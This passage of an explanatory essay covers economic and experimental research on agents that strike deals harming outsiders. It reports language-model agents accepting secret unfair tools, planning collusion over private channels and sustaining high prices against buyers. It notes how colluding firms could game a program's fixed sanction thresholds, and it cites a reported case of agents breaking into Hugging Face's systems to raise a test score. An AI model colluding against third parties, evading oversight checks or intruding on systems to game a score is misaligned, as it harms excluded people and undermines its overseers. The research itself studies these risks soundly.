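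In 2008, Yeon-Koo Che and Kathryn Spier studied financing deals that exclude the potential victims of an accident. Suppose a business has assets of 10, and an accident would cost bystanders 10. If the owner puts in all the money, the victims can claim the full 10. If the owner puts in 2 and borrows 8 against the assets, the lender is repaid first and the victims get only 2. With a 10% chance of an accident, the loan costs bystanders 0.8 on average, and the owner and lender can share that amount through a cheaper loan. They profit because the business cannot pay everyone after an accident and the law puts the lender ahead of the victims.

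Outsiders can also react to a deal while it is in force. Li (2026), in *Contracting against a Non-contractible Outsider*, analyses a principal whose contract with one agent can't depend on the action an outsider chooses. One application is a government that subsidises a domestic company that competes with a foreign one.

Say the price is 12 minus total output and production costs nothing. Without a subsidy, each company makes 4 units and earns 16. The government wants the domestic company to make 6. The foreign company would then do best to make 3, and its profit would fall to 9.

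How large the subsidy must be depends on what the domestic company expects:

- If it expects its competitor to make 3, it earns 18 by making 6 units and 20.25 by making 4.5, so a subsidy of 2.25 is enough.
- If it expects its competitor to make 4, it earns 12 by making 6 units and 16 by making 4, so it needs 4.

A subsidy of 2.25 therefore leaves an equilibrium in which nothing changes. Li proposes also offering smaller subsidies for intermediate outputs, such as about 0.75 for 5 units. The company then prefers to produce a little more whatever it expects, which rules out the old equilibrium. The government can get 6 units by paying slightly more than 3 instead of 4, and it never has to pay the smaller subsidies.

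The foreign company loses 7 in this example, but welfare rises by 3.5 because buyers gain from the lower price. In other applications the outsider may not lose at all. Li's result is about how to make a deal work when an outsider is free to respond, not about whether the deal does any harm.

### Alliances among learning agents

In an early experiment, two learning agents discovered a deal that shut out a third. Hughes, Anthony and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, gave each of three players five chips of its own colour. On its turn, a player had to give one of these chips to another player or throw it away. When the players had no chips of their own colour left, whoever held the most chips won a prize of 1, shared if there was a tie.

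Two players can beat the third by exchanging chips, but each would do even better by accepting chips and giving none back. Agents that learned separately ended up discarding all their chips, so each got a third of the prize.

Hughes and colleagues then let two of the agents sign contracts. Each turn, a player could name a partner and propose an action for both of them, and if two proposals matched, the game enforced them. The two agents learned to exchange chips and took half the prize each, leaving nothing for the third. When all three could sign contracts, they competed to be in the winning pair. The prize was fixed, so these alliances redistributed payoffs without lowering total welfare. The agents were small neural networks trained only on this game, so their behavior is weak evidence of what a language model would do when it first gets such an opportunity.

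Learning agents don't always respond to binding offers as the theory predicts. In *Game Manipulators*, Ramírez, Kolumbus and colleagues (2023) simulated an outsider that tries to extract money from one of two players. The outsider demands a fee of 3 and commits to a response if the player declines, which is to pay that player 2 for choosing a particular action. The other player would respond to that action in a way that leaves the first player with 6. Paying the fee would leave the first player with 7, so a player that reasons backwards from the end of the game should pay.

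The simulated no-regret learners declined the offer and took the 2, because this did better on average against the moves the other player might make. The outsider would have been better off making no offer. Ramírez and colleagues tested only a few versions of one small game, but A could make the same mistake if it assumed B would respond to a payment by reasoning through every later move.

### Language models offered a secret advantage

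In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) tested whether language models accept an advantage over other players when they are free to decline it. Four agents play either a bluffing card game or a game in which they pick apples and must keep a river clean for more to grow. One agent can accept a private message channel or a private strategic hint. If it accepts, it picks a partner, and both get the tool only if the partner agrees. In the basic offer, the agent is told that the tool is secret and unfair to the others.

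Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, and the other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. The partner's consent still mattered, as it does for A and B. GPT-4.1 accepted the private hint every time but nearly always chose Claude as its partner. Because Claude refused, only 3% of these offers led to an alliance.

Zeng and Rudzicz then described the tools neutrally, without mentioning unfairness but still stating that access was private and exclusive. Qwen2.5-72B now accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hint 90% of the time, while Claude accepted the channel 100% of the time and the hint 49% of the time. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted. When the offer raised ethical concerns, acceptance fell to between 0% and 16% among the larger models. A is unlikely to mention such concerns when it asks B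 to skip a security check.

It is less clear that accepting the neutral offer shows a willingness to harm others, because a player in a bluffing game might reasonably assume that a private channel is part of the game. However, Zeng and Rudzicz checked whether the two models that had refused would accept anything described neutrally, and those models accepted harmless tools only 0–37% of the time. Removing the explicit instruction to maximise survival and points also reduced GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hint from 100% to 14%, though it still always accepted the channel.

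The tools hurt the excluded players. In the apple game, these players' cumulative scores largely stopped rising while the allies kept earning, and the excluded players almost stopped cleaning the river or freezing rivals. Equality, measured on a scale where 1 means equal scores, fell from 0.937 without tools to 0.670 with the channel and 0.786 with the hint.

In the card game, players expose a bluff by challenging it. Allies with a private channel cut their challenge rate from 97.6% to 30.7%, and their average score rose from 10.33 to 31.80 points a game. About 74% of their messages contained a promise not to challenge each other.

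These results come from only four small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and three random seeds per condition. The larger models that refused or accepted the offers never played the games. The hint also told allies in the card game not to challenge each other, so challenges dropped under that tool partly because the agents followed this instruction. The private channel gives better evidence because the agents wrote the messages themselves.

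### Planning to collude and doing it

The AI evaluation organisation METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents pursuing a test score had harmed an outside company, Hugging Face, by breaking into its systems in July. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites the incident as a reason to study both what agents tell each other and what they do.

They use tasks where the best joint outcome is known, such as dividing software work among a team. Overall regret is the difference between that outcome and the one the team reached. This is a different quantity from the regret of a learning agent. Nakamura and colleagues also calculate how much agent $i$ could have gained by changing only its own action:

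$$\delta_i=\max_{x_i'}r_i(x_i',x_{-i})-r_i(x_i,x_{-i}),$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $x_i$ its action and $x_{-i}$ the actions of everyone else. The coalition advantage is the average of $\delta_i$ outside a suspected coalition minus the average inside it. A positive number means that the coalition's members came closer to their best available rewards than the others did.

This measure would miss the harm in the running example. After A pays B 3, each earns 6 and would get 5 by backing out, so neither has regret. C has no regret either, because it has no action to change. The coalition advantage is 0 even though C has lost 10. Overall regret is 10 − 2 = 8, but only if whoever defines the task counts C's payoff. In the team tasks, every agent has a choice, so the problem is less severe.

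In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private channel without suggesting that they collude. They compared 19 models with and without the channel, using the same ten random seeds in both conditions. Another language model rated the conversations from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion. The channel raised this rating by 0.51 on average (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). The coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel may not have changed what the agents did.

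Nakamura and colleagues use the phrase "collusion on paper" for agents that plan to collude and then mostly choose other actions. Sometimes the agents seem to have been bad at colluding. A pair of Kimi-K2 agents that were told to favour each other gained little even when they moved first, although better actions were available to them.

The higher ratings may also partly reflect harmless teamwork. In one published message from the private channel, an agent suggests dividing up tasks to avoid duplication, as a good colleague would. Human raters agreed with the automated judge moderately well on its simplest question and less well on the other two. The experiment also can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having an extra way to communicate.

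There is some evidence of collusion in actions for at least one model. When Nakamura and colleagues ran GPT-4.1-mini with 50 seeds instead of 10, the private channel raised its coalition advantage by 2.18, with an interval of 0.07 to 4.30. They chose this model because it had already shown a large effect, which makes a false positive more likely, and they describe the result as exploratory.

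## What holds a price cartel of agents together, and what sanctions do to it

A price cartel is another deal at an outsider's expense, in this case the buyer's. Suppose A and B now sell the same service to C. In every period, each charges either a high or a low price. If both charge the low price, they are competing and earn 4 each. If both charge the high price, they earn 10 each. A seller that undercuts the other takes nearly all the sales and earns 16.

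| Prices | A | B | C, compared with competition | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both low | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| A low, B high | 16 | 0 | −9 | 7 |
| Both high | 10 | 10 | −15 | 5 |

When both prices are high, C loses 15 but A and B gain only 12, because C buys less.

In the earlier deals, A could pay B for its consent or sign a contract. A cartel has no such support, because courts don't enforce agreements to keep prices high, and A and B may never have exchanged a message. In a single period, each seller does better by charging the low price, whether the other charges the high price (16 instead of 10) or the low one (4 instead of 0). So if high prices last, the reason must be the sellers' later dealings or how they learn.

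### When a cartel sustains itself

Suppose A and B both charge the high price until one of them undercuts it, then charge the low price forever. Let $\delta$ be the discount factor, the value today of a unit of profit in the next period. It is lower if an agent is impatient or if the market might close. A perfectly patient agent that expects a 5% chance of closure each period has a $\delta$ of 0.95.

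Staying in the cartel earns 10 in every period, while cheating earns 16 once and 4 in every period after that. The cartel sustains itself if

$$\frac{10}{1-\delta}\;\ge\;16+\frac{4\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which simplifies to $\delta\ge 6/12=0.5$. A cheater gains 6 now and loses 6 in every later period, so an agent that gives the future enough weight won't cheat.

Now suppose an authority fines cartel members, and the expected fine is $x$ per period. A 10% chance of a fine of 20 would make $x$ equal to 2. A seller that cheats still owes the expected fine for that period, but nobody pays once the cartel has collapsed. The three profits become $10-x$, $16-x$ and 4, and the condition becomes

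$$\delta\ge\frac{6}{12-x}.$$

At $x=2$ the threshold is 0.6, and at $x=6$ it reaches 1, so no cartel can survive. The fine works by making the cartel's future less valuable. It doesn't change the immediate gain from cheating, because the seller owes it either way. Very patient agents are therefore hard to deter. At $\delta=0.9$, they can sustain the cartel until $x$ exceeds about 5.3. If the authority didn't fine a seller in the period it cheated, the threshold would be $(6+x)/12$, or about 0.67 at $x=2$, so a fine of the same size would break up more cartels.

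The calculation assumes that A and B see each other's prices after every period, value the future equally and never return to high prices once punishment starts. It also assumes that the expected fine stays the same and that paying it doesn't end the cartel. If they returned to high prices after two periods of punishment, the threshold without fines would rise from 0.5 to about 0.62. A single period of punishment would not deter an agent whose $\delta$ is below 1.

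Always charging the low price is an equilibrium even when the condition holds, so we can use the inequality to determine when a cartel can last, but not whether learning agents will form one.

### Punishment, habit and shared bias

Prices can also stay high when nobody would punish a cheater. An agent may have learned to charge a high price and may never try another. Its rival could then earn 16 in every period by undercutting, and the high price lasts only because the rival doesn't try other prices either. Or the two sellers may use copies of one model that tends to set high prices. The discount factor doesn't determine the outcome in either case. A fine can still work, but only if the agents read about it or learn from paying it.

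*LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) models two sellers who share a bias because they take recommendations from the same language model. The model has some propensity to recommend high prices, which changes with periodic retraining, and an output fidelity, which is how closely its recommendations follow that propensity. Below a critical level of fidelity, prices always end up competitive. Above it, competitive and collusive pricing are both stable, and which one prevails depends on the model's initial propensity. Developers raise fidelity when they set up a model to give consistent, reproducible answers, so they could raise prices without intending to.

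The payoffs in the table suggest why. If both sellers always get the same recommendation, high prices earn 10 and low prices earn 4, so retraining on the results favours high prices. If the recommendations are independent, the low price earns more whatever the other seller charges, so retraining favours low prices.

Cao and Hu also find that infrequent retraining on large batches makes collusion more certain for a model that already leans towards it, because large batches average out the chance results that might have moved it towards competition. These results come from a stylised model, not measurements of real sellers. The title of a later version, *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, drops "collusion", which seems right for a mechanism that works without an agreement or a threat.

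Other work also suggests that similarity between agents matters. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) finds that agents have difficulty reaching an equilibrium in which they all make profits above the competitive level, unless the firms use the same pretrained algorithm or agree on its settings. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that pairs of equally patient language models kept prices high and that differences between agents generally weakened collusion. A difference in model size alone did not weaken it and could even strengthen it, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

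### From Q-learning to language models

Emilio Calvano and colleagues published the best-known experiment on pricing agents in 2020. Their agents used Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each situation. It tries actions at random, especially at first, and updates the estimates as profits come in. Two such agents, which could communicate only through their prices, learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one cut its price, the other responded with cuts that faded over several periods, a milder version of the punishment in the inequality.

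Economists still argue over whether such results reflect real punishment or flaws in the learning process. Q-learning is also impractical for most sellers because it needs a long and costly training period and competitors can easily exploit it.

Language models can set prices without that training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, placed two GPT-4 agents in a market closely based on Calvano's. Each run lasted 300 periods. Each agent saw prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, and wrote plans and insights for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. The agents could not exchange messages.

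Fish and colleagues compared two prompts over 21 runs each. One repeated that the goal was profit, and the other pointed out that a lower price usually sells more. Prices exceeded the competitive level under both but were higher under the first, where total profit came close to a monopolist's. When asked directly whether lower prices sell more, agents under the first prompt answered correctly in all 20 samples, so the different wording changed how they used that information.

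To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues restarted the runs from an early period and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent's next price rose by about 5% of the monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by about the same amount. The replacement also erased the agent's insights, but this can't easily explain why the two kinds of sentence had opposite effects. Plans to avoid price wars therefore seem to be part of the cause.

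Patience had less effect than the inequality suggests. In 12 further runs, the prompt told agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, and the average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 under the unmodified prompt. But the instruction didn't specify a discount factor, and an agent with a $\delta$ of 0.99 also prefers earlier profit, so this is only a weak test of the theory.

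The latest version of the paper, from August 2026, includes a replication with GPT-5.2. The average price in the replication was 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under monopoly. The average profit was 27.19, compared with 22.29 and 33.75. High prices were therefore not limited to an older model, though profits fell well short of a perfect cartel's.

### Forcing an agent to cheat

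We can't infer from high prices alone that a cheater would be punished, because there is nothing to punish when nobody cheats. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) use a forced-deviation test, in which they make one agent break a pattern of play in a copy of the game and check whether the others punish it.

To measure how a seller responds to a rival's price cut, researchers pause a running market and copy everything in it, including each agent's history, notes and upcoming random draws. In the copy, they force one agent to cut its price for one period, typically by 10%, and then let both versions continue. Suppose both sellers were charging 1.81 and the forced cut takes one of them to 1.63. If the other seller charges 1.63 in the next period of the copy and 1.81 in the original, it has matched the cut in full, which counts as a response of 1.

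Even a seller that maximises only its current profit follows a rival's price cut to some extent, by 0.29 to 0.44 per unit in this market, so a response above zero isn't necessarily punishment. Tran and Yu therefore look for a larger response than that, and they check whether the cheater ends up worse off. To make sure the method could detect punishment, they also tested agents they had told to punish. One of these, a Qwen3-8B agent, responded by 1.72 per unit, and cheating against it lost money.

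Researchers tested three kinds of agent: Q-learners, small language models trained by reinforcement learning, and language models that were only prompted. In Calvano's pricing game, Q-learners punished a price cut by cutting their own prices 1.3 times as much, which made the original cut unprofitable. In a simulated asset market, Q-learners also held back their trading, going 86% of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level. But when one trader was forced to deviate, the other didn't react, and the deviation was profitable. The agents had held back because random noise sometimes made aggressive orders look unprofitable, and they had stopped placing them.

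The results of training the language models with reinforcement learning depended on the training partner. The main model, Qwen3-0.6B, at first charged far more than a monopolist would and ignored its rival.

- Trained against copies of itself, it learned to add a fixed markup of half a unit to its cost. Prices fell to roughly the competitive level, and it ignored price cuts.
- Trained against a rival that copied its last price, it learned to keep its own price high. Two copies then earned 1.50 times the competitive profit. Neither responded to a 10% cut, so a cheater would have gained 0.39 of a period's competitive profit. Tran and Yu describe these agents as deterred, since they had learned to fear punishment but not to carry it out.
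- Trained against a rival that often undercut it, the model learned to match the cuts. Two copies earned 1.49 times the competitive profit, and a 10% cut now cost the cheater 0.18.

The last two pairs are the clearest evidence that outcomes don't reveal collusion. Both pairs charge about twice their cost in nearly every period and earn almost the same profit, so an authority that saw only prices and profits would treat them alike. But in one pair, either seller could profitably undercut the other in the next period.

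The punishment made a 10% price cut unprofitable in only four of nine training runs, and only narrowly in two of those. Cuts of up to 5% were profitable even when the other seller matched them, because the two sellers were charging more than the monopoly price.

A full price war would have stopped the rival from undercutting for ten periods and earned more than matching the rival's price. No language model learned to wage one without help. Reinforcement learning strengthens actions that a model already tries, and in each of the nine runs the model tried a war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to a price cut. Q-learners, which try every price, learned to wage a war in 49 of 50 runs, but with about 30 times as much experience. When Tran and Yu made the model respond with a war one time in ten during training, it learned to wage one in all four runs, though in three of them only in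 situations like those where they had forced it.

Of nine set-ups of prompted models in the pricing game, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched a 10% cut almost exactly, yet it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Many other high prices came from crude rules. A strategic seller should multiply its price by ten when the currency unit is multiplied by ten, but under Tran and Yu's own prompt, this change shifted the prices of six of seven set-ups relative to the competitive and monopoly prices.

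The models' written responses were a poor guide to their actions. Open-weight models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated. Similarly, the agents that planned to collude in Nakamura and colleagues' study mostly didn't.

These results weaken part of Fish and colleagues' evidence that agents punish each other. They found that an agent's price tends to follow its rival's previous price, with a coefficient of 0.10 under the prompt that produced the highest prices. But Tran and Yu found a coefficient of 0.21 for an agent told to consider only the current period, which has no reason to punish a rival. The experiment with replaced plans is stronger evidence, but it shows only that agents try to avoid a price war, not that their rivals would start one.

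Tran and Yu trained only small models, with up to 4 billion parameters, and didn't test GPT-4. Their method would miss an agent that tolerates one price cut and punishes the second. It also requires a copy of the market and everyone in it, which an authority investigating real companies would rarely have.

### One seller that doesn't respond to threats

Punishment deters only a seller that takes it into account, and a no-regret learner may not. Suppose A is a no-regret learner and B charges the high price. In every period when A also charges the high price, it earns 10 when undercutting would have earned it 16, so its regret grows by 6. This calculation leaves out the punishment that undercutting would have brought. A no-regret learner can't let its regret keep growing at this rate, so A eventually undercuts, and B then has to punish A or accept the loss.

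A more general theorem covers markets with any number of sellers. If one seller in an equilibrium among pricing algorithms switches to a no-regret strategy while the others keep theirs, the market price falls substantially, though not necessarily to the competitive level. The theorem requires that the switching seller's profit was no higher than the median. The strategy can be simple, such as mostly choosing whichever price has paid best so far, so one human setting prices this way could break a cartel of algorithms.

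But this protection can disappear if the other sellers adapt. When one seller commits to a no-regret algorithm and a second then optimises against it, prices can approach the monopoly level without either seller making a threat. With many possible prices instead of two, the second seller can vary its own price so that the first seller's best reply is also a high price. Requiring one seller to use a no-regret algorithm would therefore not be enough to protect C.

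### Fines, warnings and written prohibitions

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sanctions break up collusion among language models. Two firms sold two products and chose how much of each to make, and prices fell as total output rose. Each firm could make one product for 40 and the other for 50. The firms could collude by dividing the market, each leaving one product to the other.

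The experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash against copies of themselves and against each other, with 90 runs per condition. The collusion tier, from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), measures how much each firm specialises and how much one firm dominates each product, compared with the competitive equilibrium.

| | No rule | Written prohibition | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
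| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The prohibition was a notice in the prompt that banned collusion and market division but set no consequences for violations. Sanctions lowered the mean tier for all six model pairings.

A program with fixed thresholds enforced the sanctions. Each round, it checked whether the firms were changing output in step, keeping their quantities unusually similar, specialising or dominating a product. A first violation led to a warning. If the pattern continued, the firm lost 35% of its profit for the round, then 75%, then 100%, with a minimum fine of $200. The program could also suspend a firm, but did so only 12 times. Two rounds without a violation earned a firm credit towards a lower fine. Every round, each firm read a notice with its own status, its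 competitor's status and advice on how to recover.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a condition for deterrence, $pS\ge\Delta\pi$, where $p$ is the chance of a sanction, $S$ its expected cost and $\Delta\pi$ the extra profit from colluding. In the example with A and B, the extra profit is 10 − 4 = 6, so the threshold is $x=6$, the point at which no cartel survives. With certain detection, a 35% fine would only raise the required discount factor from 0.5 to about 0.61. A 75% fine would leave a colluding seller with 2.5, less than the 4 it could earn by competing.

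The agents had time to react to the sanctions, but little opportunity to learn how to evade them. The first sanction took effect around round 5 on average, and agents could see up to 30 rounds of history along with their own notes. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs included at least one sanction, so many agents changed their behavior only after paying a fine. But nobody updated the models' weights, so no agent had thousands of attempts to discover the thresholds.

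Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might game fixed thresholds. For example, a firm could regain good standing only if market concentration (the sum of squared market shares) was at most 0.65. A 77–23 split meets that limit, though it is more concentrated than the competitive equilibrium of 64–36.

The size of the improvement is also hard to interpret because the program penalised specialisation and dominance, the same things the tier measures. The notices told firms to diversify, so some of the effect may come from this advice rather than from the fines.

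A high tier doesn't always mean that buyers are worse off. In the 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues that this one replicates, agents often settled on about 80 units of a product from the cheaper producer and 5 from the other. The price is 100 minus half the total output, so it would be 57.5, below the competitive equilibrium price of 63.3. The supposed colluders may also have earned less than they would have by competing. Their total profit of 79,829 without any rule equals about 28 rounds of equilibrium profit, so this would be true if the runs lasted 50 rounds, as in the earlier experiment. Some of them may have just got into the habit of specialising. A forced-deviation test could check this by making one firm expand into the other's product.

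Written prohibitions can also work. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* reports that an anti-collusion prompt pushed GPT-5 Mini's prices below the competitive equilibrium and almost down to cost. In *Institutional AI*, by contrast, the notice was followed by a higher mean tier for the same model (3.60 instead of 2.93). One possible reason for the difference is that a seller in a pricing game can obey by charging less. The notice in *Institutional AI* banned specialisation and also told firms to maximise profit, and these instructions are harder to reconcile when each firm is better at making a different product.

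The effect of oversight also varies between models. Anto and Vazquez, in *Oversight is Not Compliance*, compared three ways of supervising a pair of pricing agents: logging their decisions, asking them to revise a price once, and vetoing prices. Vetoes brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices down to the competitive level, and revision requests brought DeepSeek-Chat V3's below it. GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices above the competitive level under all three. A method that an authority has tested on one model could therefore fail when a seller switches to another.

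## How the odds of an audit and the size of the penalty set behaviour

The cartel calculation used a fixed expected fine. In practice, an auditor decides how often to check, and a check is worth its cost only if there is a violation to find. The auditor's effort and the agents' behaviour therefore depend on each other.

A and B, treated here as one player, can again do the job in a clean or a dirty way. The dirty way earns them $g=2$ more (12 instead of 10) and costs C 10. An audit costs the auditor $c=1$. If it finds a violation, the pair pays a fine of $F=20$ and the auditor earns $b=5$. The pair and the auditor choose at the same time. In each cell below, the first number is the pair's payoff compared with an unaudited clean job, and the second is the auditor's payoff.

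| | Audit | No audit |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty | −18, 4 | 2, 0 |
| Clean | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

No cell is an equilibrium, because in each one either the pair or the auditor would gain by switching. That leaves a mixed equilibrium, in which each side must be indifferent between its two actions, because otherwise it would simply choose the better one. Let $p$ be the chance of an audit and $q$ the chance of a violation. Then

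$$g-pF=0\;\Rightarrow\;p=\frac{g}{F}=0.1,\qquad qb-c=0\;\Rightarrow\;q=\frac{c}{b}=0.2.$$

The auditor checks one job in ten, the pair does one job in five the dirty way, and C loses 2 per round on average.

### Why a larger fine leaves violations unchanged

Suppose the fine doubles to 40. If the auditor kept checking 10% of jobs, the pair would lose by going dirty and would stop. But the auditor would then find no violations and would check less, until the expected fine was back to 2 at an audit rate of 5%. Violations would return to 20%, the rate at which an audit's expected benefit to the auditor equals its cost. The fine doesn't affect that rate because the auditor doesn't receive the money.

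| Change | Audit rate | Violation rate | C's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20% | 2 |
| Fine doubles to 40 | 5% | 20% | 2 |
| Gain from the dirty way doubles to 4 | 20% | 20% | 2 |
| Cost of an audit halves to 0.5 | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Auditor's reward doubles to 10 | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Audits miss half of all violations | 20% | 40% | 4 |

The larger fine saves 0.05 per round in auditing costs, but violations fall only if audits become cheaper, more accurate or more rewarding for the auditor. If the auditor kept the fine as its reward, doubling the fine would halve violations. Raising the fine past 2 also matters, because a fine below that wouldn't deter the pair even if the auditor checked every job.

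Neither formula includes C's loss of 10. Once the leak has happened, even an auditor that cares about C has no extra reason to check. If the audit took place before release and prevented the leak, the same auditor might value a discovery at 15 instead of 5, and the violation rate would fall to about 7%.

Paying the pair for good behaviour can increase violations. Suppose the auditor must pay a bonus of 1 whenever it checks a clean job. A wasted audit now costs 2, so the violation rate has to rise to (1 + 1)/(5 + 1), or 33%, before checking is worthwhile. *Encouraging compliance* (2014) describes the same asymmetry as the standard prediction for inspection games, in which fines for violators reduce violations but bonuses for compliant people increase violations.

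Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, contrast this model with Gary Becker's 1968 economic analysis of crime. Becker took the chance of detection as given, so a heavier punishment meant less crime. The political scientist George Tsebelis argued in 1989 that inspectors respond as well, so a heavier punishment changes the amount of inspection rather than the amount of crime.

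### An auditor that commits to a rate

The result changes if the auditor announces an audit rate and cannot depart from it. At any rate above 10%, the expected fine exceeds 2 and the pair always does the job cleanly. At 11%, auditing costs 0.11 per round and C loses nothing. Welfare after audit costs is 9.89 per round, compared with 8.3 in the mixed equilibrium. A larger fine helps here, because with a fine of 40 the auditor could commit to just over 5% and get the same compliance for half the cost.

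The auditor's promise is hard to keep once the pair complies, because every audit then costs 1 and finds nothing. An auditor paid for discoveries would gain by skipping audits, and the pair might not notice for some time. Even if the auditor keeps its promise, there is a 10% chance that 20 jobs in a row pass without an audit. The chance of 40 in a row is below 1%, so a run that long gives the pair good reason to doubt the promise.

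Whoever employs an auditor may not notice if the auditor stops checking. In *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* (Buechel and Muehlheusser, 2016), an authority delegates monitoring to an agent and sees only how many offenders the agent detects. If there are no detections, the agent may have deterred everyone or checked nobody. More generally, when several monitoring rates produce the same number of detections, the authority can enforce only the lowest of them.

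For example, suppose the pair's gain from the dirty way varies evenly between 0 and 4 from job to job, and the fine is 20. At an audit rate of 5%, the pair goes dirty whenever it would gain more than 1, which is 75% of the time. At 15%, it goes dirty only 25% of the time. Audits catch it in 3.75% of jobs at both rates, so the authority can't tell them apart and gets the 5% rate, which takes less auditing. The highest rate it can enforce is 10%, where half the jobs are dirty. Doubling the fine would lower this maximum rate to 5%, and half the jobs would still be dirty. Buechel and Muehlheusser show that a heavier punishment can even weaken deterrence. They also find that if the auditing agent strongly wants to curb offences for its own sake, only high monitoring rates are enforceable, and paying the agent more per detection leads to less monitoring and more misbehaviour.

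These problems are easier to solve if someone can observe the audits themselves. A company could pay its auditor for each check instead of each discovery, or have a separate program choose the jobs at random and log whether the auditor checked them.

### Several targets and a costly penalty

So far the auditor has had one kind of job to check and could impose a fine without any loss to itself. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) drops both assumptions. Its main example is a hospital that audits how employees use patient records. The hospital can check only one of $n$ targets, and it chooses the probability $p_i$ of checking each. It also chooses a penalty $x$, which lowers its payoff by $ax$ whether or not anyone is fined, because the fear of heavy fines can make a workplace less productive. The hospital commits to these choices, and the employee then attacks the target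 that gives them the highest payoff.

If the employee attacks target $i$, the two payoffs are

$$\text{hospital: }\;p_iU^a_D(t_i)+(1-p_i)U^u_D(t_i)-ax,$$

$$\text{employee: }\;p_i\left(U^a_A(t_i)-x\right)+(1-p_i)U^u_A(t_i).$$

Here $U_D$ and $U_A$ are the values of the attack to the hospital and the employee before any penalty. The superscript $a$ means the hospital audits that target, and $u$ means it doesn't. The hospital does worse when an outsider, such as a journalist, discovers the violation.

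In a simplified version of the running example, A and B provide two services a day and can do one of them the dirty way, gaining 2 from the first or 6 from the second. The auditor can check one service a day. With a fine of 6, its best policy is to check the second service on five days in six. The pair still does one the dirty way, because it expects to gain 1 from either service (2 − 1 or 6 − 5). With a fine just above 8, the auditor can deter both violations by checking the second service three days in four. If each unit of the fine costs the auditor 0.1 a day, the increase costs about 0.2, far less than the 10 that C would otherwise lose.

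Finding the best policy is harder with many targets. If the penalty is fixed, the problem is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly. If the hospital also chooses the penalty, the problem is no longer linear, because the employee's payoff multiplies the penalty by the audit probabilities. The hospital's result can also rise and fall several times as the penalty increases, so a simple search may miss the best penalty. Blocki and colleagues solve one problem for each target that the employee might attack and keep the best answer. They show that the best policy with a positive penalty usually divides the other targets into two groups. The hospital never checks the first group, and it checks each target in the second just enough to make it no more attractive than the one the employee attacks. This structure lets them approximate the best policy to any desired precision in a time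 that grows polynomially with the number of targets.

Committing to a policy gives the hospital a better payoff than any equilibrium without commitment. The policy also doesn't have to be secret, because the calculation already assumes the employee knows it. But this only works if the employee responds optimally and the hospital knows the employee's payoffs, which it would rarely know exactly.

### Cycles among learning agents

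Nobody in the mixed equilibrium has a positive reason to choose exactly the right odds. Agents that learn from reward have no reason to stop there, and they tend to circle it:

1. Audits are rare, so the dirty way pays and the pair uses it more.
2. Violations rise above 20%, so audits pay and the auditor checks more.
3. Audits rise above 10%, so the dirty way loses money and the pair uses it less.
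4. Violations fall below 20%, so audits lose money and the auditor cuts them, which returns play to the start.

Average behaviour can still match the equilibrium. Let $\bar p$ be the share of rounds with an audit, $\bar q$ the share with a violation and $m$ the share with both. If both sides are no-regret learners, then over a long run each earns at least as much as it would have from either fixed action, up to a vanishing error:

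$$2\bar q-20m\ge\max(0,\,2-20\bar p),\qquad 5m-\bar p\ge\max(0,\,5\bar q-1).$$

Only $\bar p=0.1$, $\bar q=0.2$ and $m=0.02$ satisfy all of these conditions. In this game, no-regret learning leads to the same averages as the mixed equilibrium, although it generally allows a wider set of outcomes. C therefore still loses 2 per round on average, though the losses may come in bursts.

The argument fails if one side's regret doesn't vanish. An agent that remembers only its last few jobs, or that keeps making equally large adjustments, may have lasting regret. Random errors also affect the outcome. Rauhut and Junker simulated 1,000 potential offenders and 1,000 inspectors over 1,000 periods. Each agent remembered how often its past opponents had offended or inspected, and chose the action with the highest payoff against that frequency. Crime and inspections swung widely, but their averages came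 close to the equilibrium.

When Rauhut and Junker added noise to the agents' estimates, the swings quickly disappeared and punishment began to reduce crime. In the extreme case, an offender guesses the chance of inspection at random between 0 and 1 and offends if $g/F$ exceeds the guess. In the running example, the pair would then go dirty 10% of the time, and doubling the fine would reduce this to 5%. Punishment deters these agents because they don't track how inspectors respond to it.

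### Experiments with people

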